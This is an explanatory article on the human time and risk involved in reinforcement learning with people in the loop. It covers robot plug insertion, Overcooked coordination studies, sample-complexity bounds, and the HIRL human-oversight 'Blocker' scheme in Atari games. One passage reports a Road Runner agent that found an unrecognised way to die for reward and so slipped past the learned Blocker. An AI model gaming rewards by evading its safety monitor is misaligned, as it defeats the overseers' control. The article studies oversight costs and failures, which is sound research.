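# The cost of exploration in reinforcement learning with people in the loop

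## Exploration, feedback and the places people occupy in the loop

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns a task by trying actions and using the results. The agent receives a number, called the reward, when things go well, and training adjusts it to collect more reward over time. Nobody gives the agent the correct action for each situation, so it has to explore, which means trying some actions whose outcomes it does not yet know. Exploration takes machine time and human attention, and it sometimes breaks parts. Many agents learn with a person involved, who may judge the agent's behaviour, stop it when it looks dangerous, or share the task. Learning then also takes up that person's time and can put their safety at risk.

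### An arm, a plug and an operator

One example is a robot arm that has to push a plug into a socket while an operator watches. In the connector experiments of *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks with Visual Inputs* (2019), errors as small as 1 mm could make the robot fail consistently, and once the plug touched the socket, the robot had to push hard enough to overcome friction.

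Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, trained a robot arm on this task, and their set-up illustrates the basic terms. The state is the information the agent has at a given moment, which here consists of pictures from two cameras on the arm's wrist, plus the gripper's pose, its velocity and the forces on it. An action is a small shift or rotation of the gripper, on the order of a centimetre per step. The reward is 1 when the plug sits fully in the socket and 0 otherwise, and a person marks the successes by hand. An episode is one attempt, which begins about 15 cm from the target and ends at success or after 300 steps. The policy is the agent's rule for turning a state into an action. Here it is a neural network, which is changed by training.

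Training seeks the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards, $E[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t]$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Liu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.97. They trained one policy from a roundabout demonstration of 99 steps, and the finished policy needed only 54. At the start of an episode, a success at step 54 is worth about 0.2 and a success at step 99 about 0.05, so the shorter route scores roughly four times as well. The agent found that route by exploring, since nobody had shown it.

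*A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020) defines the value function as an estimate of the future reward to expect from each state under the current policy. Many robot systems learn a similar function, $Q(s,a)$, which rates an action $a$ in a state $s$. HIL-SERL, the system presented in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024), adjusts $Q(s,a)$ towards $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$, which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state $s'$ and the action $a'$ that the policy would take there. These updates spread value backwards from a success. When a robot is learning to insert a part into a socket, for example, the first success raises the estimate for the final push, and later updates raise it for the position just above the socket and then for the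 approach. Before any success, every reward is 0, so there is no value to spread.

The update needs a state, an action, a reward and the next state, regardless of who chose the action. Learning from actions that another policy chose is called off-policy learning, and it lets the agent reuse its own old attempts and the operator's movements. HIL-SERL draws half of every training batch from a store of human demonstrations and corrections, and the rest from experience gathered during training.

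At each step the agent can exploit, by taking the action it currently estimates to be best, or explore, by trying another. A robot arm that only exploits may get stuck. Liu and colleagues describe training runs in which the movements shrink until the arm oscillates around one spot. Constant exploration wastes attempts and makes the arm knock into things. The policy in HIL-SERL outputs a spread of possible movements, and its training objective rewards keeping that spread wide, so the arm keeps trying variations on whatever currently looks best.

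### What one trial costs a teacher, a guard and a participant

Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* that reinforcement learning has people in the loop throughout its development, learning, evaluation and deployment. During learning, a person can be a teacher who gives feedback on the agent's behaviour, a guard who blocks actions or takes over the controls, or a participant who is part of what the agent acts on. The burden of a single trial differs greatly among these roles.

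Teaching an agent can take little work. In *Event2Reward* (2026) an operator judges whether the plug is fully seated, and that one judgement covers an episode of up to 190 steps. Feedback can also be a comparison, a demonstration or a piece of advice. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had contractors compare pairs of one- to two-second video clips from Atari games and simulated robots. Each comparison took three to five seconds. A reward model, trained on those answers to predict which behaviour people would prefer, then scored everything else, so people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions and spent between 30 minutes and 5 hours on an experiment. The teacher's work grows with the number of queries, not with the number of steps the agent takes between them. The drawback is that feedback always arrives after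 the action, as Arzate Cruz and Igarashi point out, and it may concern one moment or a whole stretch of behaviour, so the agent has to work out what the person meant.

A guard has to watch for as long as the agent is running, even when there is no need to step in. In the insertion experiments of *RLIF* (2023), each attempt takes up to five seconds of the operator's attention, whether or not the operator takes control with the 3D mouse. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had a person watch every frame of an Atari game for four and a half hours, with the game slowed down so that the person could keep up. Published figures can leave out time spent watching. *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (2026) defines "human effort" as the total time the installer had control, so an installer who watched a full three-hour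 training run and steered for ten minutes would be recorded as ten minutes of effort.

When a person is a participant in the task, no trial can run without them. In *Real-World Human-Robot Collaborative Reinforcement Learning*, Shafti, Tjomsland and colleagues (2020) built a tray that a robot arm tilts to roll a ball into a hole. The agent controls one axis of tilt and a person controls the other, and neither can solve the game alone. The person's behaviour is part of the state, because the agent observes the tilt that the person causes. Each trial takes up to 40 seconds, so 80 training trials take up to 53 minutes of a person's time, not counting rests. An earlier paper on a similar set-up, *Human-Robot Collaboration via Deep Reinforcement Learning of Real-World Interactions* (2019), says that people were long left out of training because deep learning needed an enormous amount of data,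 and that wear on the machines also limited real-world training. Simulating the human partner is difficult too, because it is hard to reproduce how a person adapts.

One person often holds several roles. In *RLIF*, a takeover also puts a negative reward on the step just before it, so the guard teaches by intervening. An older scheme, in *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2020), sorts human input by who has control: the person during demonstrations, both during interventions, and the machine during evaluation. This works well for teachers and guards but has no obvious place for the tray player, who shares control throughout and isn't correcting the machine.

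### Four kinds of cost

"Exploration is expensive" can mean at least four things, and they need separate accounts.

- Environment steps are the actions the agent carries out. Sample complexity, the usual measure of learning speed, counts the steps or episodes that a method needs to reach a stated quality of policy.
- Elapsed time is what the clock shows, including resets and computation. Shafti and colleagues prepared a starting agent with eight trials and 30,000 network updates in about 15 minutes. Eight trials last at most five minutes and 20 seconds, so most of that time went on something other than play.
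- Human time includes preparation. Before HIL-SERL starts to learn, somebody spends around five minutes collecting examples of success and failure and then records 20 to 30 demonstrations. Training with an operator on hand takes another 1 to 2.5 hours.
- Harm is damage, or the risk of it, to people, the robot or its surroundings. It has no natural exchange rate with the other three.

Having an operator ready to step in saved a lot of robot time on the plug task but required the operator's attention. Liu and colleagues tested SERL, a predecessor of HIL-SERL that starts from demonstrations but allows no takeovers, and it succeeded in 0 of 50 test episodes after eight minutes of training. HIL-SERL, with the operator's help available, succeeded in 50 of 50 after the same training time. The construction study found a similar gap on an assembly task. After three hours, a standard algorithm without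 the installer's help had a 0% success rate, compared with 92% for HIL-SERL.

Liu and colleagues object to relying on a human operator, citing fatigue, uneven reaction times and the cost of labour. Their system, AutoSERL, replaces the operator's takeovers with automatic ones derived from a single demonstration. It also needed eight minutes for the plug. For a USB connector it needed eight minutes where HIL-SERL needed six, but for hanging a spoon on a hook it took 35 minutes and HIL-SERL took 70.

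The eight-minute result may not hold for other plugs, because the plug was already in the gripper and both plug and socket started in the same places every time. In *ReF-HIL* (2026), the robot had to grasp the plug before inserting it. Its method reached 91.7% success, and no competing method exceeded 5%.

Making exploration less harmful can also take up people's time. In *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility* (2026), an operator demonstrated the task inside a digital twin, a simulated copy of the robot and its workplace, where a failed attempt could not make the real arm collide with anything. The operator did not have to supervise training, but recording the demonstrations took a 60-minute session in virtual reality. The measurements come from only one person.

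In *PAKT* (2026), guiding the robot arm by hand instead of using a hybrid interface cut the time for initial demonstrations by 8% to 22% and the number of interventions by 34% to 64%, with similar final success. The comparison again involved one operator. Hand guidance also requires the operator to touch the arm, and these figures don't account for any risk from that contact.

### Safety during learning and safety afterwards

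A final policy is safe if it behaves acceptably once training is over. Safety during learning is a stricter requirement because it covers every step of training, including the early ones, before the agent has learned anything. Saunders and colleagues adopt this stricter standard. They define a catastrophic action as one that the human overseer would not accept under any circumstances, even at the very start of training. For example, a car that is still learning may drive too slowly, but it must never hit a pedestrian.

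Ordinary trial and error cannot meet that standard. The agents are model-free, meaning that they learn which actions bring reward without learning to predict what the actions will do. Saunders and colleagues argue that such an agent learns to avoid a catastrophic action only after trying it, or something similar, and being penalized.

An agent can keep causing accidents even after it has been trained to avoid them. Saunders and colleagues tested this in three Atari games, where they defined certain outcomes as catastrophic, such as moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong. Agents without any oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. Other agents trained first under a person who blocked every catastrophe, and then with only a penalty for causing one. In Pong the penalty was larger than anything the agent could win in an episode, so it could never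 gain by causing a catastrophe. The catastrophe rate fell a long way but levelled off above zero. Saunders and colleagues attributed this to forgetting, because an agent that has stopped making a mistake also stops seeing evidence that it is a mistake, and occasionally has to relearn this.

That result concerns 2017 algorithms in toy games, and other methods may forget less. It is harder to avoid the mistakes an agent makes before it learns, at least when the agent has no prior knowledge of the danger. Trial and error can therefore produce, at best, a policy that is safe once training ends.

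Even a fully trained policy may still cause harm if the reward doesn't account for it. The plug arm gets a reward of 1 for seating the plug, even if it scrapes the contacts on the way in. Luo and colleagues guarded against such damage with a separate low-level controller beneath the policy, instead of relying on the reward. They limited the commands this controller would follow, because it had to be safe enough for the agent to explore with random actions. After their robot assembled a computer motherboard using the trained policies, the computer started up. This is good evidence that training had not damaged the parts, though it comes from only one machine.

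Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, named safe exploration as one of five practical research problems. They observed that common exploration rules choose actions at random or treat the unfamiliar optimistically, without trying to avoid danger. More sophisticated exploration could be worse, since a bad plan followed consistently may do more damage than random actions. Designers can program protection against particular accidents, such as making a robot helicopter climb when it gets too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all beforehand.

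Amodei and colleagues doubted that having a person check risky actions would scale, because exploratory actions may be too numerous to check or come too fast to judge. The plug arm shows both difficulties on a small scale. At ten commands a second, eight minutes of training contain 4,800 actions, and the operator doesn't judge each one. The operator watches the overall movement and grabs the mouse when it looks wrong. That may be good enough for a plug, but Saunders and colleagues mention agents that train for 100 million steps, which at the same rate would take about 116 days of nonstop watching.

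So the agent would have to pick out the few actions worth asking about, which Amodei and colleagues regard as a key challenge. Another is finding something safe to do until the answer comes. A robot arm above a socket can usually hold still, but a robot carrying a heavy box, an example from elsewhere in the paper, may do harm by stopping.

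## Why exploration takes so many trials, and more when people react to the agent

The plug-inserting robot needed only eight minutes because it started from a demonstration or had an operator ready to help. Without either, an agent may need more trials than any operator could sit through. A simple puzzle shows why.

### A lock with 20 steps

Suppose a lock opens after 20 correct button presses in a row. Each step offers one right button and one wrong button, and a wrong press resets the lock and ends the episode. An agent that presses at random gets all 20 right with probability $1/2^{20}$, so on average it succeeds once in 1,048,576 episodes. At 10 seconds per episode, that takes about 121 days.

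Now suppose the agent remembers which press caused each reset. There are only two buttons, so if it fails at step 7, the other button is the right one for that step. It can therefore fail at most once per step, and it opens the lock by episode 21, after at most three and a half minutes.

Speeding up the trials can help far less than changing how the agent explores. Random pressing would still take 29 hours on a machine that ran 100 times as fast. At the original speed, ten extra steps would raise the random agent's time to about 340 years, while the agent with a memory would need at most ten more episodes.

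Memory works so well here because the reset immediately follows the mistake. If the lock gave no feedback until the 20th press, even an agent with perfect memory would have to try the codes one by one, which would take about half a million episodes on average.

Combination locks are a standard example in the theory of reinforcement learning. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) uses one to show the weakness of a common exploration rule, ε-greedy, under which the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally a random one. The agent starts with every estimate at zero and learns nothing from its failures until it happens to make a full run of correct choices. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) notes that ε-greedy is merely slow in problems where each choice stands alone. In a lock, the reward ε-greedy loses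 compared with the best policy grows exponentially with the number of steps.

### Sparse rewards, delayed credit and many states

Few real tasks are as hard to explore as the lock, but many share the features that make it slow. One is sparse reward. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. Both cooks receive a reward of 20 only after they put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup, put it in a dish and carry it to the serving area. Agents that move at random will rarely get that far, so Carroll and colleagues added small rewards for useful steps, such as putting an onion in the pot, and gradually reduced them to zero during training.

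A related problem is that when the soup finally arrives, the agent has to work out which of its many earlier actions helped. The delay also affects which actions are worth trying. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) explains that an action can be worth taking even if it brings no reward or immediate information, because it may lead to a place where the agent can learn something. Random deviations seldom last long enough to reach such a place. *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2014) concludes that provably efficient exploration must be directed toward informative actions and sustained over several steps.

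An agent needs more trials when there are more states, because it has to learn what to do in each one. Agents often can't list all their states. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, gave their cooking agents a colour picture of 56 by 56 pixels, or 9,408 numbers. An agent that sees the world this way has to generalize from similar pictures, and how well it generalizes affects how many trials it needs.

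### How many episodes the best method needs

Theorists have worked out the cost exactly, up to constants and logarithms, for tabular problems. In these the states and actions are few enough to list, and the agent learns about each combination separately. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, proved that one algorithm reaches the required quality within about

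$$N \approx \frac{S A H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, with high probability. Here $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, and $H$ the number of steps in an episode. Each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted gap between the learned policy's expected total reward and the best possible total. The result is minimax, which means that the algorithm achieves this figure even on the hardest problem of a given size, and that no algorithm can do better on all such problems.

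The formula counts episodes of $H$ steps each, so the total number of steps is about $SAH^4/\varepsilon^2$.

The lock needs only two states in this framework, "on track" and "failed", because the theorem allows the correct button to differ from step to step. Opening the lock is worth 1, so $\varepsilon = 0.5$ means the policy must open it at least half the time. The table compares the two agents above with the formula, without its constants and logarithms.

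| Steps in the lock | Random pressing, average episodes | Minimax formula, episodes | Agent that remembers failures, most episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 16,000 | 11 |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 128,000 | 21 |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 1.02 million | 41 |

Doubling the length of the lock multiplies the formula's figure by eight, but it raises the number of episodes needed by random pressing from a million to a trillion. Avoiding that growth is the main benefit of good exploration. The formula still gives far more episodes than the lock requires, because it has to cover noisy problems, in which the agent must repeat an action many times to learn its average result. Zhang and colleagues note that the worst-case figure would be no lower if the learner could jump to any state on demand, so most of the remaining episodes are needed to average out noise. They also prove tighter results for nearly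 deterministic environments.

Larger problems need formulas that account for generalization. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, surveys these and gives one for problems in which rewards and transitions are linear in $d$ known features. Learning then takes about $d^3H^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, regardless of the number of states. Steier warns against applying such a formula to features taken from an arbitrary deep network, because the linear assumption may fail, and the guarantee depends on it. For a robot that learns from camera images, these results therefore show what increases the number of episodes a task needs but don't give a reliable estimate of that number.

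### Why curiosity can lead to danger

Zhang and colleagues' algorithm is optimistic, which means it estimates from past data how the environment responds, then plans as if actions it knows little about were better than it has estimated. A common way to do this is to add a bonus that shrinks each time the agent tries the action. In the lock, an untried button starts with a high estimate that drops after a failure, so the agent switches to the other button, as the agent with a memory does.

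Counting tries is useless when the agent never sees the same picture twice. Novelty bonuses instead reward the agent for observations that seem unfamiliar. One method, random network distillation, trains a network to predict the output of a second, fixed network, and adds a bonus where the prediction is poor. *Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces* (2019) tested it on a noisy lock with four actions and dead ends. With 20 levels, uniformly random actions would reach the reward about once in a million episodes. PPO, a widely used training algorithm, performed reasonably well with this bonus, given enough episodes.

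Neither kind of bonus distinguishes the unfamiliar from the dangerous. If an operator always keeps their hands away from a robot's gripper, the robot has no data on contact with a hand, so the bonus for trying it stays high. An accident can also earn a bonus, because a camera knocked sideways produces pictures the agent has never seen. A penalty for harm can outweigh the bonus, but only once the agent has learned to expect the penalty. How often this causes accidents depends on the robot and the limits its designers set.

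Efficient exploration still reduces the total harm. If every wrong press of the lock broke something, random pressing would cause about a million breakages before the first success, while the agent with a memory would cause at most 20. However, faster learning is not enough when even one breakage is unacceptable.

### People as part of what the agent explores

The environments discussed so far stay the same while the agent learns about them, but people change their behaviour in response to the agent. Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023) call behaviours that can influence each other "interactive behaviours" in *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors*. In their example, a robot and some pedestrians plan paths around each other and signal each other to move aside.

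Even a partner with fixed habits makes the problem bigger. In a kitchen with ten free floor tiles, a single cook can stand on any tile, face four ways and hold an onion, a dish, a soup or nothing, which makes 160 combinations. With a second cook, who can't stand on the same tile, there are 23,040. In the minimax formula, the worst-case number of trials is proportional to the number of states, so it rises 144-fold. In practice the increase may be much smaller, because a network can generalize and many of the combinations hardly matter.

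Partners also differ from one another. Two cooks can circle a kitchen clockwise or anticlockwise, as long as both go the same way. Ten independent habits like this, with two options each, would make 1,024 possible partners. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) examined such conventions in a study with 25 people. The convention that ordinary training produced worked well in only half of the situations where the choice of convention mattered, so an agent that knew only that one would have been badly prepared for the rest.

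When people adapt to the agent, its earlier data also becomes out of date. Suppose a robot and a person bump into each other in a corridor because both keep to the north side. Each learns that the south side is better, so next time they collide there. The robot's record of the first meeting was accurate, but the person has changed since, partly because of that meeting.

*A survey on deep reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction* (Yu, 2026) says this violates the usual mathematical model, which assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same chances of leading to each result. The assumption holds if the state includes everything the person has learned, but the agent can't observe that directly, and including it would make the state space even larger. The problem also makes off-policy learning less useful. Reusing old attempts saved trials in the plug task because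 the socket didn't change, but old attempts with a person show how that person behaved before they got used to the robot.

A teacher's feedback can also go out of date. Gu and colleagues cite experiments by MacGlashan and colleagues in which people's feedback depended on the agent's current policy. Praise for a clumsy early attempt may mean only that the attempt was better than the previous one.

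### What the Overcooked experiments found

Carroll and colleagues tested whether agents trained with other agents could work with people. They recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens, or about 18,000 steps per kitchen. They used half of these games to train a model to imitate a human player, and then trained an agent to cooperate with that model. They used the other half to train a second model, which stood in for a human during tests. They compared the agent trained with the first model to one trained by self-play, in which an agent practises with itself, and to one from a group of three agents that trained together.

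The agents trained only with other agents scored very well with their usual partners and much worse with the stand-in. In one kitchen, the self-play agent used only the top pot. It waited there for a soup while its partner, who used both pots, filled the bottom one. The agent trained with the human imitation learned to use both.

The tests with real people were less clear-cut. Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people, each of whom played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human imitation did better than both others in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant over both self-play (p = .01) and group training (p < .01). But the researchers had first removed 41 games, including many in which the person seemed to be testing or obstructing the agent. With those games put back,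 the advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance (p = .06). The removal is understandable, but an agent also has to cope with people who test it to see what it does.

Based on their observations, Carroll and colleagues guess that the gap was smaller with real people because people adapted. In the smallest kitchen, self-play agents kept taking one route to the serving area even when somebody was in the way, and players learned to keep clear. The imitation couldn't learn during a game, so an agent trained with it couldn't learn that people adapt.

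Strouse and colleagues tried to avoid using human training data. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, first trains 32 self-play agents that differ only in their random starting values, so that they may settle on different conventions. It saves a beginner, a half-trained and an expert version of each, which makes 96 partners, and then trains a new agent to cooperate with all of them. The partners don't change during this stage, so the new agent must do all the adapting.

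Including beginners and half-trained partners in training more than doubled the number of soups the new agent delivered with a stand-in for a human player, from an average of 4.7 per game to 10.6. Enlarging the population of training partners helped up to a point, with 8.4 deliveries for a population of 4, 10.6 for 32 and 10.8 for 128.

In the human test, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a mixture of agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with any competing agent, including one trained with a model that imitated human players, as in Carroll and colleagues (p < .001 for each). People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent as a partner, though only narrowly over the agent trained with the human imitation (p = .047).

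This is good evidence that varied artificial partners can replace human ones during training, at least in this game, but weaker evidence against using human data. The competing agent's imitation of human players had learned from only 6,000 steps per kitchen, about 20 minutes of play at the speed of the test games. Strouse and colleagues also relied on human data when developing Fictitious Co-Play, using an imitation of human players to compare versions and choose the population size.

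Researchers want to avoid training agents with human partners because the agents need so much practice. In Carroll and colleagues' work, the agents trained as a group took 5 to 11 million steps each, depending on the kitchen. At 300 steps a minute, the speed Strouse and colleagues used for their games with people, that practice would take a person 278 to 611 hours. Strouse and colleagues trained each of their own agents for a billion steps, which would take more than six years of nonstop play at that speed. In simulation, with many games running in parallel, it took three to eight days.

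### Training with human partners since 2025

Recent work still mostly keeps people out of training and looks for better artificial partners. Strouse and colleagues worried that harder games might need an unrealistically large population of partners, and suggested explicitly training the partners to differ from one another. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) does this by training 16 self-play partners with an objective that rewards differences in playing style. It also uses versions of the partners from earlier in training to provide different levels of skill. The paper then tests its agent with a separate population of unfamiliar artificial partners. This is a fair test of how well the agent copes with new partners, but they are produced by the same method as the training partners and, unlike people, don't learn during play.

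*Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) combines a generative model of partners with adversarial training. In its human test, 40 people each played six rounds, with a different agent each time. The researchers chose the most complex kitchens, including one where cooks can make two dishes from different ingredients, so that an agent has more possible strategies to recognize.

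Carroll and colleagues also suggested in 2019 that training one agent across many kitchens might force it to learn more general ways of cooperating. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies both the partners and the kitchens. In its study, 73 people played with agents from six methods, including Fictitious Co-Play, and the paper reports that its own method coordinated best. If that holds up, varying the kitchens is another way to save human time, though the study didn't measure how much human practice the methods would replace, only how well people and agents played together.

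These studies all took place in a game where a collision wastes a second or two, so nobody had to stand next to a robot while it learned when to give way.

### How far the evidence supports Gu and colleagues

Gu and colleagues propose a framework in which a robot first explores safely, then aligns its idea of safety with people's values, and finally collaborates with them. All three stages involve interactive behaviour. Gu and colleagues write that exploration involving such behaviour "can be intricate and time-intensive", particularly in unstable, uncertain or unknown environments. The paper contains no experiments, so evidence for this claim must come from elsewhere.

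There is fairly strong evidence that coordinating with a partner is intricate. Two research groups independently found that agents that played almost perfectly with themselves failed with partners who used a different pot or walked the other way round. The agents failed because two players can combine their behaviours in so many ways.

How long training takes depends on the task and the method. Millions or billions of simulated steps would be impossible with a human partner, but training in the tray game of Shafti and colleagues took less than an hour of play. That agent controlled only one axis and didn't start from scratch. The Overcooked figures come from methods designed for simulators that run many steps quickly, so they don't show the least practice an agent would need.

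None of these experiments isolates how many extra trials an agent needs because its partner adapts. To measure this, researchers could train identical agents with two kinds of partner, one that learns during training and one that stays fixed, and count the steps each agent needs to reach the same score. Until somebody does this with people, the size of the effect is unknown. For some tasks, an adapting partner could even reduce the number of steps, since a person who learns to work around the agent's mistakes leaves it less to learn.

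Gu and colleagues also argue that two-way communication would save people time. The robot could ask questions and explain what it is doing, and the person could ask the robot about its model of the task. This is plausible, because a person who understands what the robot is about to do may need to intervene less. But the Overcooked experiments don't test whether questions and explanations save more time than they take. Their suggestion that human knowledge should guide exploration has mixed support. Human knowledge helped Carroll and colleagues' agents, but Strouse and colleagues got better results from varied artificial partners than from a small amount of human data.

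## Estimating the human time a training run will need

Some training runs, such as an hour of robot practice, are short enough for a person to watch in full, but a run of 100 million steps is not. Anyone planning a run needs to estimate how many hours of watching it will take and whether a program could do some of it. Saunders and colleagues worked on both problems in 2017. In their scheme, human intervention reinforcement learning (HIRL), a program learns to imitate a person's decisions about which actions to block, then takes over. They also derived a formula for the hours the person has to put in first.

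### A guard who trains a replacement

At the start, a person checks each action the agent proposes before it reaches the game. If the action would be catastrophic, the person replaces it with a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty in place of the usual reward. The software records every state and proposed action, and whether the person blocked it. Two of the researchers did this job in the Atari experiments, for 4.5 hours per game.

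The game then pauses while a neural network, the Blocker, learns from this record to recognize the actions the person would block. It scores each action and blocks any that score above a threshold. Missing a catastrophe is much worse than blocking a harmless action, so the threshold can start very low, blocking many actions, and rise until the agent has enough freedom to learn the game.

After that the person leaves, and the agent trains at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours under the Blocker, which stays in place permanently. The Blocker must also replace each action it blocks. In Pong it always moved the paddle up. In Space Invaders, where the catastrophe was shooting one's own defensive barriers, it let the agent move but not fire. In Road Runner, where the catastrophe was dying on the first level, it made the agent choose again.

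A player can avert all of these catastrophes at the last moment, which isn't true of every bad outcome. An agent that loses a point in Pong may have made the decisive mistake hundreds of frames earlier, and a guard would have to understand the game well to notice it. Saunders and colleagues left such cases out, so their time estimates apply only to dangers that a person can recognize just before they happen.

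### Where the hours go

An observation, in this calculation, is a state together with the action the agent proposes in it. The person's total time, $C$, is the average time it takes to judge one observation, $t_{\text{human}}$, multiplied by the number of observations. Most observations are safe, but the Blocker needs a certain number of catastrophic ones, $N_{\text{cat}}$, before it can recognize them reliably. If the person sees $\rho$ observations for every catastrophic one, then collecting $N_{\text{cat}}$ of them means judging $\rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$ observations altogether. Therefore

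$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds to judge each observation. One observation in 166 was catastrophic, so the person had to judge about 19,920 observations to find the 120 catastrophic examples the Blocker learned from. This took about 15,936 seconds, or 4.4 hours.

The ratio $\rho$ was this low because the agent was new to the game and kept steering its paddle into the forbidden zone. After about 200,000 frames it had learned to avoid the zone, and $\rho$ rose to around 100,000. If the person had started with an agent that was already this safe, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 9.6 million seconds, which is about 110 days without a break, or 333 eight-hour working days.

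Examples of danger take much more human time to collect when the agent already avoids danger, but most developers would prefer to start with a safe agent, such as one that has practised in a similar environment. Agents that learn faster can cause the same problem, because they soon stop producing examples. An agent that rarely attempts anything dangerous may still need a Blocker, because one attempt in 100,000 frames means ten in every million, and the agent may behave worse in its new surroundings than in the old ones.

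Examples also take a lot of human time to collect when the danger is hard to reach. Saunders and colleagues imagined treating every fall from a ledge as a catastrophe in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with many rooms. They estimated that the algorithms of the time might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges, and that a person would need at least a year to watch them. At 0.1 seconds per frame, which they give as the lower limit for a person, watching would take about 2,800 hours, or 347 eight-hour days. At the speed of the Pong guard, it would take two and a half years without a break.

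A thousand falls in the first room might not help the Blocker much in the other rooms, where it has to recognize ledges it has never seen. Space Invaders had a smaller version of this problem. After the person blocked the agent from shooting the left barrier, the agent stayed to the left of it and didn't go under the other two for many episodes. The researchers estimated that getting examples from all three barriers would take 70 hours of labelling. They reduced this to a few hours by starting some episodes with the agent in the centre or on the right.

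It is therefore safer to work out $\rho$ separately for each kind of danger, because the rarest kind can determine the total. Suppose a robot is about to spill something once in 200 observations and about to trap a cable once in 5,000, and the Blocker needs 100 examples of each. The person would see enough spill examples in 20,000 observations but would need 500,000 to see enough cable examples. Pooling the two gives a $\rho$ of about 192 and an estimate of fewer than 40,000 observations, which would include only about eight cable examples.

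### What the Blockers prevented

In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents trained with HIRL caused no catastrophes and still became good at the games. They seemed to improve faster than agents that only received penalties. The Pong Blocker also worked for agents other than the one that had supplied its examples, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. A team can therefore reuse a good Blocker with new agents, which spreads the labelling time over several projects.

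Oversight worked less well in Road Runner. It cut deaths fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but at the lower rate an agent would still die about 1,600 times in 16 million frames.

An earlier Blocker for the same game had done much worse. An agent in Road Runner can score more by dying at the right moment and replaying part of the first level than by moving on to the second. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote, the character that chases it. The Blocker failed to recognize the danger, presumably because this position looked unlike the others in the game. The death rate then rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

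The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 training frames, then retrained the Blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. Those 20 minutes were a very good use of human time compared with the hours spent producing the labels.

The failure also means the formula may underestimate the human time needed, since it covers only one round of labelling. When an agent can gain from an accident, training will reinforce any variation in its behaviour that gets past the Blocker. The person may have to do more rounds of labelling as the agent's behaviour changes, and Saunders and colleagues suggest planning for this.

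### Why penalties alone did not stop the catastrophes

Penalties did not make the Blocker unnecessary, because agents that faced only penalties never quite stopped causing catastrophes. In Space Invaders, the algorithm limited every reward and penalty to one point, so a penalty could not outweigh everything the agent stood to gain. In Pong, the penalty was large enough but still didn't work, and Saunders and colleagues ran a test to find out why.

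One plausible explanation was that the agent forgot what it had learned (catastrophic forgetting). The other was chance, because the agent chose its actions at random from learned probabilities and might sometimes pick a catastrophic one. The researchers counted how often a trained agent attempted a catastrophe with the Blocker in place, with learning on and off, and with the agent either choosing at random or always taking its most probable action.

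| Attempted catastrophes per episode | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses at random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Agent takes its most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

While the agent was still learning, it attempted catastrophic actions more often after the randomness was removed from its choices. Switching off learning cut the attempts by three quarters with the randomness and to zero without it. This is strong evidence that forgetting caused most of the problem in Pong. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it assigned to a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3.

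An agent like this needs a guard for as long as it keeps learning. Freezing the policy once training ends would prevent further forgetting, but the agent could then no longer adapt to anything new.

### Making an estimate for a new project

A team can use the formula for another task after measuring its terms in a short pilot, but shouldn't reuse the 2017 figures. Suppose a robot arm is learning to clear glasses from a table, and the team wants to block every action that would knock one over. In a one-hour pilot with the robot slowed down, the guard judges one action every half second, or 7,200 actions, and blocks 12 of them, so $\rho$ is 7,200 / 12 = 600. If the team guesses that the Blocker will need 150 examples, the labelling will take 0.5 × 600 × 150 = 45,000 seconds, or 12.5 hours.

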